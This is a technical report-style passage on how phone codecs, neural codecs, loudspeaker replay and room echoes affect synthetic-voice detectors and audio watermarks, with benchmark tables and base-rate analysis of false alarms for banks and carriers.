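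This explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated the cause. A test would need to run the same codec at a fixed bitrate with concealment on and off, or with and without its voice model. The study lists only a range of bitrates for each codec. The gap between EVS and Opus is also small, about one clip in 300, and AMR-WB did slightly better than EVS although it uses the same kind of voice model.

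An unfamiliar codec made more difference. When Shi and colleagues trained the detector without EVS and Speex and then tested it on them, the error rate was between 2.6% and 3.5%, depending on which features the detector used. With all six codecs in training, the average error rates were between 0.15% and 0.67%. In the hardest test, the detector was trained on three codecs with at most 5% packet loss and tested on the other three with 10% or 20% loss. One version's error rate reached 10.3%.

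The simulation leaves out irregular packet timing, echo, loudspeakers, background noise, and the AMR and G.711 codecs. *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) captured some of the missing effects by sending speech through Zoom and other platforms. Its collection of about 600 hours pairs each transmitted clip with the original. Microsoft's study of real phone calls tests telephone use more directly.

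### Low bitrates and unfamiliar speech

The October 2026 study by Abdullah and colleagues shows how detectors perform without such careful preparation. The team trained one XLS-R detector on clean speech from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge and another version on speech from seven neural codecs. They tested both, along with a larger detector that other researchers had built on XLS-R, on In-the-Wild, a collection of human and fake recordings found online. The table gives the equal error rates.

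| Processing before detection | Trained on clean speech | Trained with seven neural codecs | Larger XLS-R detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28% | 18.04% | 1.32% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus, 24 kbit/s | 10.94% | 18.75% | 1.71% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus, 12 kbit/s | 25.13% | 25.56% | 6.18% |
| DAC | 8.65% | 17.28% | 7.57% |
| Mimi | 12.05% | 18.50% | 12.65% |
| SNAC | 36.87% | 25.28% | 43.57% |
| WavTokenizer | 43.31% | 33.67% | 40.96% |
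| Average of seven neural codecs | 23.53% | 23.44% | 27.77% |

The detector trained on clean speech coped with 24 kbit/s, but its error rate tripled to 25% at 12 kbit/s. Many mobile calls use a similar bitrate, but mobile codecs such as AMR-WB and EVS could give quite different results. The researchers compressed each clip with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random. Unlike MP3, Opus is designed for speech at 12 kbit/s, so the 25% combines results from mildly and severely degraded clips. The larger detector had an error rate of 6.18% at 12 kbit/s, so a low bitrate alone need not ruin detection.

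After the neural codecs SNAC or WavTokenizer, however, even the larger detector was close to guessing. Li and colleagues also found neural codecs especially damaging among the 18 kinds of processing they tried, including some that left the speech sounding good. Larger versions of Whisper held up better in their tests, but each increase in size helped less than the last.

Abdullah and colleagues tried to fix the problem by showing the detector each training clip before and after a neural codec and penalising any difference between the two sets of features. On a different collection, Fake-or-Real, this cut the average error rate on neural codecs from 41.9% to 9.8%. On In-the-Wild, it brought almost no improvement on neural codecs and more than doubled the error rate on unprocessed speech. Training with only one codec, Higgs Audio V2, worked better on In-the-Wild, reducing the average error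 rate on neural codecs to 19.3% and the error rate on unprocessed speech slightly, to 7.3%.

### Hidden synthesis and suspicious humans

Compression can hide the traces that mark speech as synthetic, or add similar traces to human speech. Either effect raises the equal error rate, so a bank can't tell from that rate alone whether to expect more missed synthetic voices or more human callers flagged as synthetic.

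In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compared coded human speech with uncoded synthetic speech to measure how much the codec makes people sound synthetic. They also compared uncoded human speech with coded synthetic speech to measure how much the codec hides synthesis.

At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec mainly worsened detectors' scores for human speech. Synthetic speech stayed easy to recognise, perhaps only because the codecs' own traces made it sound even more synthetic. X-Codec, which gives more weight to the content of speech, changed the scores for human speech relatively little but hid more of the signs of synthesis.

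Kim and colleagues measured where AASIST's internal representation of each clip fell on a line from the typical human clip to the typical synthetic one. The DAC codec at 0.5 kbit/s moved human speech almost to the synthetic end but barely moved synthetic speech. When both human and synthetic clips went through the codec, AASIST's error rate was 63.5%, worse than guessing, because the human clips tended to look more synthetic than the synthetic ones.

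A bank receives calls over many kinds of line, so it routinely has to compare detector scores from different channels. If a customer calls over a satellite link whose codec behaves like low-rate DAC, and a fraudster injects a synthetic voice into a clear line, the detector may well score the customer as more suspicious.

Conventional codecs may cause a milder form of the same problem. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports a test that imitated a lossy codec by reducing the difference between loud and quiet passages and raising the background noise. All three detectors tested became more likely to flag human speech as synthetic. They had apparently learned to associate flat, slightly noisy sound with synthesis.

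Kim and colleagues propose changing the codec instead of the detector. They added small networks to DAC, increasing its size by less than 2%, and trained them to preserve AASIST's classifications as well as sound quality. At 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's error rate fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. RawNet2 was not used in the training, but its error rate also fell, from 25.7% to 13.2%. The bitrate and the format of the coded data stay the same, but a network operator or app maker would have to adopt the modified codec at both ends.

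### Should resynthesised human speech count as fake?

Many speech generators now produce audio with a neural codec's decoder. Researchers often can't get enough samples from commercial generators, so they pass human recordings through such a codec and train detectors to label the result synthetic. The detectors learn to recognise the decoder, which helps them detect speech from generators that use it. But if a phone call uses the same decoder, the detectors will flag human callers as synthetic.

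In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with each label. The table gives equal error rates for one of their XLS-R detectors. In the middle column, the detector has to distinguish untouched human speech from the output of a generator that uses the codec's decoder. In the last column, it has to distinguish human speech sent through the codec from synthetic speech from six generators.

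| Codec and its label in training | Finding synthetic voices that use the codec | Accepting human speech sent through it |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, not used | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| EnCodec, labelled human | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| EnCodec, labelled synthetic | 1.7% | 36.8% |
| Mimi, not used | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| Mimi, labelled human | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Mimi, labelled synthetic | 6.2% | 36.5% |

For EnCodec, the human label is clearly the better choice. It cuts errors on coded human speech by almost three quarters, and the detector still finds synthetic voices that use EnCodec about as well as before. For Mimi, the human label leads the detector to accept many more human speakers, but it also doubles errors on voices from CSM, a conversational generator that uses Mimi. In a second detector, errors on those voices almost quadrupled.

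Xiao and colleagues conclude that a codec's output should be labelled human if the codec was designed for compression, and synthetic if it was designed mainly to generate speech. They see no good answer yet for codecs that do both well. A telephone company would have to give more weight to how people use the codec than to its design. If customers' calls start to arrive through Mimi, a company that labels its output synthetic would be treating ordinary calls as evidence of fraud.

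Abdullah and colleagues argue that detectors trained with the synthetic label are the most fragile under neural codecs. Their results support this on the ASVspoof speech, where three such detectors had average error rates of 18% to 30%, compared with 6% to 9% for four others. The two groups' error rates overlap on In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real. The larger detector in the table above is one of those three, and it was excellent on ordinary compression, so the label is a poor predictor of how a detector will perform on today's phone lines.

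### Features that last

Telephone detectors can most safely rely on evidence within the telephone band and on broad properties of the voice that a codec must preserve to keep speech intelligible. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) compared 36 simple measurements of pitch, loudness, timing and spectrum on clean speech. Only four separated human from synthetic speech by a wide margin, and all four concern the first formant.

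The first formant is the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth, usually between 200 and 1,200 Hz, and it moves as the mouth opens and closes. In the 2019 ASVspoof training data, it averaged 666 Hz in human speech and 553 Hz in synthetic speech, and it was broader and more variable in human speech. The fourth measurement is the first formant's ratio to the second.

Sukhdeve and colleagues trained a classifier on these four numbers, using only clean speech, and tested it on the seven ASVspoof 2021 conditions. The table compares its equal error rates with those of AASIST, also trained on clean speech, and a classifier that uses all 36 measurements.

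| Condition | First formant only | All 36 measurements | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 21.6% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| G.722, wideband | 22.4% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Opus, wideband | 21.8% | 20.8% | 36.8% |
| G.711, A-law version | 23.1% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| G.711, μ-law version | 25.0% | 28.1% | 24.5% |
| GSM | 22.3% | 24.1% | 35.8% |
| Public telephone network | 21.6% | 31.1% | 46.7% |

The formant classifier's error rate varies by only 3.4 points across conditions, compared with 13.1 for the full set and 23.0 for AASIST. Its error rate with all conditions pooled is 22.9%, so a single threshold seems to work almost as well as a separate one for each condition.

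AASIST's column probably overstates how much the lines increase errors. In the same study, its error rate rose from 1.7% on the 2019 test set to 23.7% on the 2021 speech without a codec. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute this rise to unfamiliar generators, but according to Liu and colleagues, the 2021 speech comes from the same 13 generators as the 2019 test set, so something else must have caused much of it. The *Comparative Study* found an error rate of only 8.15% for AASIST on the 2021 data.

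A detector with a stable error rate can still be inaccurate. At an error rate of 22.9%, the bank with 9,900 human callers and 100 synthetic ones would catch 77 of the synthetic callers and wrongly flag about 2,270 of the humans. Only about 3% of the flagged callers would be synthetic. On In-the-Wild, the formant classifier's error rate was higher, at 34.7%.

Telephone bandwidth also affects the formant measurements themselves. Downsampling speech to 8,000 samples a second and then restoring the original rate, with no codec, shifted the average first formant by about 29%. Sukhdeve and colleagues therefore recommend less confidence in the method on narrowband calls, and suggest using it to help a human examiner explain why a recording looks suspicious. Better generators may remove the difference between synthetic and human formants. One of the six generators in the 2019 training data, a voice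 converter that filters existing speech, already produced an average first formant of 660 Hz, 6 Hz below the human figure.

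## How accurate are detectors on real phone calls?

Laboratory codecs leave out much of a real call, including the phone, the room and the conversation itself. The best public test that includes these is from Microsoft. The leading detector caught 88.2% of synthetic speech fed directly into calls and 76.3% of synthetic speech played from a loudspeaker, while wrongly flagging 1% of human speech. Even with that accuracy, most calls a bank flagged would probably come from humans, because synthetic callers are likely to be rare.

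### Eighty people playing customers and fraudsters

The test set in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) is called Fraud Academy. Eighty participants around the world phoned call-centre agents, sometimes as genuine customers and sometimes as fraudsters. They improvised beyond their scripts and chose their own text-to-speech tools for the fraudulent calls.

The team removed the silences and cut the recordings into 2,263 segments, each with 20 seconds of speech. Of these, 1,143 were human and 1,120 synthetic. Participants had injected 295 of the synthetic segments into the call and played the other 825 through loudspeakers. They used at least 16 types of phone, five types of loudspeaker and ten speech generators.

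Microsoft used none of these calls to train or adjust its detectors. A detector trained on some of them could have learned to recognise particular participants or phones, and its score would then be a poor measure of its accuracy on calls from strangers.

One of the three sources of training data was ordinary laboratory speech, including two ASVspoof collections and new voice clones made with ElevenLabs, OpenAI and other tools.

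The second was about 70,000 clips that the team sent through real phone calls to a staged call centre. They injected some clips through Bluetooth or a cable and played others through a studio or portable loudspeaker. About 6,000 of the clips were human speech, which should help stop a detector from treating the sound of a phone line as a sign of synthesis.

The third source contained about 480,000 clips. Some were human speech, and the rest were copies rebuilt by neural codecs and vocoders, the networks that produce a speech generator's final waveform. The team labelled the copies synthetic.

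The detectors worked on audio at 8,000 samples a second, so the results describe narrowband calls.

### Why phone recordings helped more than a bigger model

Delgado and colleagues compared three detectors. Two used WavLM, a large pretrained speech model, and had about 317 million parameters (learned values) each. The third had 3.55 million, about one ninetieth as many.

With all three sources of training data, the small detector caught 89.4% of injected speech, the best result in the study. The leading large detector caught 88.2%, about four fewer of the 295 segments, so the two were effectively level. The large detector was much better on played speech, and Delgado and colleagues judged it the strongest overall. But the small detector with all the training data beat the large detectors trained only on laboratory speech.

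A likely reason is that a phone call removes many of the traces that detectors learn from clean clips. A larger model may find more traces, but training on clean clips does not make it rely more on the ones that remain after a call.

However, the comparison has a weakness because the team trained only the parts added to WavLM, not WavLM itself. In the leading large detector, those parts had about 1.1 million parameters, fewer than the small detector had in total. The results therefore show that a large general speech model can't replace phone recordings, but not how well it would do if the whole model were retrained on them.

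Public test collections would have been misleading about which training data to add. On a pooled sample from seven of them, the leading detector missed 25.2% of synthetic clips when trained on laboratory speech alone. Adding the rebuilt speech cut that to 16.7%, while adding the phone recordings instead cut it to 20.3%. On the Fraud Academy calls, the phone recordings generally helped more than the rebuilt speech, although there were only about one seventh as many of them.

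Using both additions cut misses on the pooled sample by 39%, to 15.3%. Delgado and colleagues report this as a 39% improvement in accuracy, so their 57% improvement on real-world calls presumably also means 57% fewer misses, rather than a 57% higher detection rate. There would then be 43 misses for every 100 before.

### How far to trust the 88.2%

Each published rate is the average of six measurements, taken after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech. A detector would probably do better than its average with 15 seconds of speech and worse with 2, but the study doesn't give results for each length.

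A 1% false alarm rate on this test set means that about 11 of the 1,143 human segments were wrongly flagged as AI. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to nearly 2%, and the range is wider if several of the 11 came from the same person. The team also appears to have set the threshold using the test calls, whereas a bank would have to set it before receiving the calls it screens.

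The fraudsters were volunteers playing a part. Real criminals may use newer generators, test their voices against detectors beforehand, or use live voice conversion, which Fraud Academy does not include. The company that collected the data also built and scored all the detectors, and because the data is private, outsiders can't repeat the test or run another product on the same calls. Still, the held-out design and the fairly poor result on played speech make these figures more believable than most in this field.

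### If one call in a thousand is synthetic

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them synthetic, and the leading detector performs as it did on injected speech. The detector would flag 88 synthetic calls and 999 human ones, so only about 8% of the flagged calls would be synthetic.

Odds give the same result. Before the check, the odds that a call is synthetic are 1 to 999. The detector flags 88.2% of synthetic speech and 1% of human speech, so a flag multiplies those odds by 88.2, making them 88.2 to 999.

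The share of flagged calls that are synthetic depends heavily on how common synthetic calls are. It is 47% if one call in 100 is synthetic, and less than 1% if one in 10,000 is. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give nearly the same figures for a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through. They recommend reporting the base rate, generators, channel and threshold alongside claims such as "99% accurate".

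The share of flagged calls that are fraudulent is even lower, because some synthetic calls are legitimate. If half of the bank's 100 synthetic calls came from customers' automated assistants, only about 4% of the flagged calls would be fraudulent. As more people use such assistants, a larger share of flagged calls will be synthetic, but a smaller share will be fraudulent.

### Checking the same call again

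A phone call gives a detector several chances to check the voice. The table shows how different rules would classify the bank's 100 synthetic and 99,900 human calls. Each check detects 88.2% of synthetic voices and falsely flags 1% of human voices. The last column assumes half the false alarms come from callers the detector flags every time.

| When the bank flags a call | Synthetic calls flagged | Human calls flagged, if errors are independent | Share of flagged calls that are synthetic, if errors are independent | The same share, if half of false alarms recur |
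|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, flagged | 88 | 999 | 8% | 8% |
| Six checks, at least one flagged | almost 100 | about 5,850 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Two checks, both flagged | 78 | 10 | 89% | 13% |
| Three checks, at least two flagged | 96 | 30 | 76% | 16% |

Repeated checks can therefore make results worse. A system that warns the agent as soon as any check exceeds the threshold catches nearly every synthetic voice but also wrongly flags almost 6% of human callers. Requiring agreement between checks works far better if the errors are independent.

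They usually won't be, because the caller's voice, phone and line stay the same from one check to the next. In the last column, about 500 human callers fail every check. Even if the bank caught all 100 synthetic callers, only one flagged call in six would be synthetic.

*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes such an error in a competition entry. On a set its developers had not had access to, the entry flagged 11.25% of the human speech as fake. The developers think the false alarms probably came from a rule that labelled recordings fake if they did not have 16,000 samples a second. If they are right, rechecking the same recordings would give the same wrong answer every time.

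*DeepFense* found severe biases related to audio quality, gender and language in detectors that otherwise performed well. If a detector misjudges a caller because of their language, checking the same caller again may repeat the error. In contrast, *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports that Resemble AI's detector worked equally well across different content and groups of speakers in a test with 10,240 samples. An unusual phone or codec could still cause repeated errors.

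Combining different kinds of evidence should help more than repeating one test, although different kinds can also fail together. *Deepfake voice detection in telecom networks* (Kiernan, Skiba and Bergstrand, 2026) describes Ericsson's concept for a detector inside the phone network that would look for unnaturally steady background sound, regular timing, suspicious numbers and phones that never seem to move. For example, a real person calling from a quiet room through a noise suppressor could trigger both the background and movement checks. The paper gives no error rates for the combined system.

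Asking a person to listen to flagged calls adds little. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements and correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips but only 64.1% of real ones. If an agent were equally accurate on the 1,087 calls that a single check flagged, and made errors unrelated to the detector's, the agent would still suspect about 63 synthetic and 359 human calls. The share of suspected calls that were synthetic would rise from 8% to only 15%, and the agent would have cleared 25 synthetic callers.

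### What South Korean carriers have measured

South Korean carriers have published the most about detection on customers' live calls, but their figures are hard to compare with Microsoft's because many of their warnings depend on the words in the conversation. Such warnings can flag a human criminal reading a familiar script but should not flag a synthetic voice confirming an appointment.

Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year* summarises the government's February 2026 description of these services. Samsung's phone app and SK Telecom's app analysed what callers said. KT's app also checked for synthetic voices and the voices of particular speakers, and LG Uplus had separate functions for synthetic voices and known criminals. An accuracy figure for a whole app therefore doesn't measure how well it recognises synthetic speech.

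KT launched its service in January 2025 and reported 90.3% accuracy after two months, according to Asia Business Daily. KT analysed 1,528 calls that had triggered a warning. It confirmed 392 of them, about a quarter, either through a police blacklist or as impersonations of police or prosecutors. It also acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and payments.

It is unclear what KT's 90% "accuracy" figure measures. KT calculated it from calls that had already triggered a warning, so it may be the share of warnings that were correct, which would not account for scams the service missed. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* interprets it as the share of actual scams that the service identified, and notes that KT did not report how often the service flagged legitimate calls.

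KT then analysed about 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and reported 91.6% accuracy, according to Financial News. KT announced synthetic-voice detection as part of version 2.0, so neither accuracy figure measures that feature.

A carrier needs a much stricter threshold than the one in Microsoft's test, because a 1% false alarm rate on 14.6 million calls would produce about 146,000 false warnings in six months. Delgado and colleagues don't say how many more synthetic voices their detectors would miss at a stricter threshold.

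GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) describes LG Uplus software that detects synthetic voices and scam conversations on the customer's phone, so the audio never leaves the device. The case study reports 95% detection accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, but doesn't specify whether the 95% applies to synthetic voices, scam conversations or both together.

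According to GSMA's shorter account of the same service, LG Uplus detected more than 5,500 "manipulated voice calls" within a month of launching its synthetic-voice feature. The account doesn't explain how the company confirmed that these voices were synthetic. The count alone is not evidence that the feature works, because a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag 5,500 out of 5.5 million human calls.

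The shorter account also credits the feature with preventing an estimated 290 billion won in losses, or about 53 million won per detected call. The estimate apparently assumes that every flagged call was a fraud that would otherwise have succeeded. If it covers only the first month, it is nearly three times the average monthly national loss to voice phishing in the first half of 2025. KT's early estimate of 16 billion won was more careful, and matches the 392 confirmed cases multiplied by an average loss of 41 million won.

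No carrier or phone maker seems to have published both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for synthetic voices on live calls. Some products don't judge the voice. Google's Fake Call Detection checks whether a call from a saved contact really comes from that contact's phone, according to InternetUA's *Телефонує "мама", але номер підроблений* (2026). Network equipment maker Ribbon has announced a network-based detector, but customers aren't expected to start laboratory trials until early 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection*.

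### Commercial detectors tested without a phone line

Hiya's detector is over 99% accurate "in both controlled and real-world scenarios", according to GSMA Foundry's *Real-Time Scam Protection with AI*. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* says vendors routinely report about 99% accuracy on their own test sets. Podonos, which evaluates voice software, instead scores every detector on the same 4,524 clips, keeps the correct answers private and uses each product's default threshold.

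Hiya did well on that test too, with 99.1% accuracy on the clips it accepted. The table gives the October 2026 results for Hiya and five other products, which Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reported in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for Neural Defend, which ranked first, but Podonos did the scoring. The last column applies these rates to a set of calls in which one in 1,000 is synthetic.

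| Detector | Synthetic clips missed | Human clips flagged | Share of flagged calls that would be synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.0% | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Resemble AI, DETECT-World | 0.4% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Hiya | 1.2% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Pindrop | 3.7% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% | 0.2% |

Reality Defender rejected 17% of the clips and Hiya 2%, so their rates cover only the rest.

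The last column is probably optimistic for the best detectors, because none of these clips had been through a phone call. The human speech also came from three well-known public collections, which vendors could have used for training. Podonos has released two telephone versions of the test that include AMR, AMR-WB, EVS and G.711 at stated bitrates, but had published no results for them by the October release.

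## What happens when speech is played aloud and recorded again?

Playing speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again makes most watermarks unreadable and lets many synthetic voices pass as human. A fraudster who holds a phone up to a laptop causes this damage, perhaps without intending to, and the phone call then adds more. A customer who plays a voicemail to a bank's agent puts a human voice through the same steps.

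### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others and spreads them unevenly in different directions. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) treats these properties as physical differences between played speech and a live voice. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played one sentence through two loudspeakers and recorded both with the same phone. Frequencies above 4,000 Hz weakened differently with each loudspeaker. This difference matters on a wideband call, but a narrowband call removes those frequencies.

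The room then adds echoes. Engineers describe them by the reverberation time, which is how long the echoes take to fade by 60 decibels, and by the ratio of direct sound to echoes. This ratio depends heavily on distance from the loudspeaker, because direct sound weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the echoes are roughly equally strong throughout the room. Moving a microphone from 0.5 to 2.5 metres away therefore lowers the ratio by about 14 decibels, and moving it from 0.5 to 5 metres lowers it by about 20.

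Echoes also change the balance between frequencies. A single echo that arrives 5 milliseconds late at half the original amplitude raises some frequencies by up to 3.5 decibels and lowers others by up to 6, with peaks 200 Hz apart. The spread-spectrum watermark described earlier changes each band by only 1 decibel.

Longer speech doesn't fix this, because the room's effect stays the same as long as nothing moves. If the watermark repeats one pattern over 63 bands, and the room shifts each band at random by about 4 decibels, the detector's average is off by about half a decibel, or half the watermark's strength, however long the caller talks. The detector would have to estimate the room's effect and correct for it.

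Delay, echoes and movement all affect synchronisation. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, but a constant delay does little harm if the detector searches for the start of the pattern. Echoes are worse because they add copies of the watermark at different delays and carry one part of the pattern into the next. Movement changes the delay during the recording. If someone moves the phone 34 centimetres further away, the sound arrives a millisecond later, or 16 samples at 16,000 samples a second.

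Clock drift between the playing and recording devices is a smaller problem over a few seconds. *LibriWASN* (2023) measured devices within 20 parts per million of a reference sound card, and cites earlier reports of more than 100. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) typically found less than 100 milliseconds of drift over two and a half hours, or under about 11 parts per million. Even at 100 parts per million, a five-second clip drifts by half a millisecond. That is one and a half cycles of a 3,000 Hz tone, which is enough to spoil a sample-by-sample comparison but hardly affects a watermark carried in the average levels of 20-millisecond frames.

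Echoes can also hide traces of synthesis by filling pauses and blurring the boundaries between speech sounds. In *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection*, Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested echo on its own by digitally adding the echoes of real rooms to synthetic clips but not human ones. One detector's equal error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.9%, and another's rose from 2.3% to 4.0%.

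Training on echoes helped only when the echoes were varied enough. Training the second detector with recordings of 234 rooms raised its error rate on the echoing clips to 8.3%. Training it with 117,000 artificial variations on those rooms lowered the rate to 2.5%. Luong and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the smaller set.

### Nine watermarks and a laptop

Wen and colleagues tested real re-recording in their survey of watermark attacks. For each of nine watermarks, they played five marked clips through a MacBook Pro's loudspeaker and recorded them with a MacBook Pro's microphone at 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres. At 0.5 metres, they also tried a USB microphone and a separate loudspeaker. They did not pass the recordings through a phone call.

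Most of the nine watermarks fell to a bit accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing. Wen and colleagues name WavMark and Timbre as the exceptions at 0.5 metres, and report that accuracy fell sharply for all nine at greater distances. Their summary table shows slightly better results, with bit accuracy above 80% for Timbre at 2.5 metres and for Patchwork, a traditional watermark, at 0.5 metres.

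Four of the watermarks also have a separate signal for whether a watermark is present at all. The table gives the reported detection figures.

| Watermark | 0.5 m, laptop only | 0.5 m, USB microphone | 0.5 m, separate loudspeaker | 2.5 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SilentCipher | 9.0% | 29.9% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| AudioSeal | 0.07% | 0.24% | 0.02% | 1.25% | 4.36% |
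| audiowmark | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These values can't all be shares of clips, because the smallest nonzero share of five clips is 20%. The small values are probably average detector scores. AudioSeal's apparent improvement with distance is almost certainly noise, because distance does not strengthen a watermark.

Five clips are also too few for a reliable rate. Even if WavMark's detector found the watermark in all five, its true detection rate at 0.5 metres could be as low as 55%. Detection collapsed across many different designs, which is stronger evidence than any single figure. The half-metre results are the most relevant to a fraudster holding a phone to a loudspeaker, though the real distance would often be shorter.

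Simulated echo is a poor substitute for playing speech aloud and recording it again. In the same survey, audiowmark's watermark survived simulated echoes, but its detector found no watermark after real playback.

None of the nine watermarks is claimed to survive re-recording, but some others are. *Audio watermarking for acoustic propagation in reverberant environments* (Del Galdo, Borsum and colleagues, 2011) describes a watermark for sound that travels from a loudspeaker to a mobile device, allowing for echoes, movement, microphone noise and other sounds in the room. *Audio Watermarking over the Air with Modulated Self-Correlation* (Tai and Mansour, 2019) describes another, developed at Amazon, whose decoder needs no explicit synchronisation with the encoder. Wen and colleagues also list DeAR, which was trained with room echoes, filtering and noise, but they did not test it.

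Some watermarks can therefore survive re-recording. But a watermark for phone calls would have to survive playback and recording in a room, followed by compression with a low-bitrate codec, and neither of the two over-the-air designs was built for that combination.

### Synthetic voices that pass as human

Detectors also do worse on speech that has been played aloud and recorded again, as Microsoft's test on real calls showed. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of playback without the phone call. Its dataset, ReplayDF, contains 132.5 hours of speech in six languages, recorded with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Half of the clips are human speech, and four speech generators produced the rest.

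All six public detectors that Müller and colleagues tried did worse on the replayed clips than on the originals. The best was a version of AASIST with a pretrained speech model. They retrained it on five different collections, and the most successful retrained model had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original clips and 18.2% after replay.

Retraining the detector with simulated rooms reduced its error rate after replay to 11.0%. The simulation used echoes measured in ReplayDF's own recording set-ups, so the detector had trained on the rooms and equipment used in the test. A bank would not have these measurements for its callers, so 11.0% is close to a best case.

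The table shows how often the detector classified each kind of voice correctly, with its threshold fixed at 50%.

| Voice | Original clips | Replayed clips | Replayed clips, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |

Nearly all the extra errors are missed synthetic voices. If the four generators were equally common, the detector would catch about 91 of 100 synthetic callers in the original audio and about 55 after replay. The false alarm rate would rise only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

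Ordinary noise does not explain the loss. When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original clips, 15 to 40 decibels below the speech, the detection rate for each generator's speech changed by about 3 percentage points at most. They conclude that replay removes traces the detector relies on. Echo evidently causes part of the loss, since training the detector on it helped. The rest may come from effects that a measured room echo does not capture, such as distortion from a loudspeaker turned up too high, but the experiment did not separate them.

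Other detectors made the opposite error. Müller and colleagues warn that the human and synthetic clips in some older training collections, including In-the-Wild, have different noise. A detector trained on them can learn to treat poor sound as a sign of a fake, and then label replayed speech as synthetic even when the speaker is human.

### Treating the voice and the loudspeaker as separate questions

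One remedy is to train a detector to recognise replay as well as synthesis. Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025), in *EchoFake*, built a collection of speech labelled as human, replayed human, synthetic or replayed synthetic. Their best detector was almost perfect on familiar generators and equipment. On new ones, it struggled most with replayed human speech, for which its F1 score dropped from 98% to 40%.

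ReplayFactor, published in November 2026, trains one part of a network to tell whether the voice is human or synthetic and another to tell whether a loudspeaker played it. The replay part also receives conventional measurements of the spectrum, which can reveal how a loudspeaker or microphone has changed the sound. Training pulls the internal representations of human clips together, whether or not they are replayed, and does the same for synthetic clips. It also pulls replayed clips together and unreplayed clips together, regardless of the voice. A final classifier combines the two parts to choose among the four labels.

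On EchoFake's unfamiliar conditions, this reduced the equal error rate to 3.05%, from 11.86% for Zhang and colleagues' detector. A fairer baseline is a detector that uses the same pretrained model but does not separate the two questions. Its equal error rate was 7.26%. Compared with that baseline, the F1 score for replayed human speech rose from 26% to 61%, a large gain, though the new detector still often confuses replayed human speech with other categories. On ReplayDF, which was not used in training, the F1 scores were only 38% for replayed human speech and 40% for replayed synthetic speech.

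He and colleagues also recorded ReplayFake-CN, a much larger collection of replayed synthetic speech. It has 184,954 Chinese utterances from 22 generators, many about everyday life or payments. The team played them through nine loudspeakers and recorded them with eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses, giving 90 pairs of devices, at distances of 10 to 50 centimetres. The table shows how often each detector correctly labelled these clips as replayed synthetic speech.

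| Test clips | Same model, questions not separated | ReplayFactor |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 84.22% | 85.44% |
| New generators | 93.97% | 96.95% |
| New devices | 82.59% | 83.00% |
| New generators and new devices | 73.30% | 73.75% |

Learning replay as a separate attribute improved performance on new devices by only 0.41 percentage points. He et al. suggest that the simpler detector was already strong because its training set was larger, with nearly 400,000 clips compared with about 40,000 for EchoFake. New equipment still made detection harder than new generators did, which is a problem for banks because callers choose their own devices.

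These accuracy figures also contain no false alarms, because every test clip was replayed synthetic speech.

### Speakerphones and voicemails

Most error rates for replay detection come from research on voice passwords, where a recording of the real customer counts as an attack. Someone who wants to know whether a voice is AI needs error rates that count replayed human speech as human. The table shows how EchoFake's two-way test, which treats all AI speech and all replayed speech as attacks, would label some ordinary and criminal calls.

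| What reaches the phone | Is the voice AI? | Did a loudspeaker play it? | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talking on speakerphone | No | No | Genuine |
| A voicemail that a customer plays to the agent | No | Yes | Attack |
| A stolen recording of the customer | No | Yes | Attack |
| A speech aid used by someone who cannot speak | Yes | Yes | Attack |
| A cloned voice played by a fraudster | Yes | Yes | Attack |

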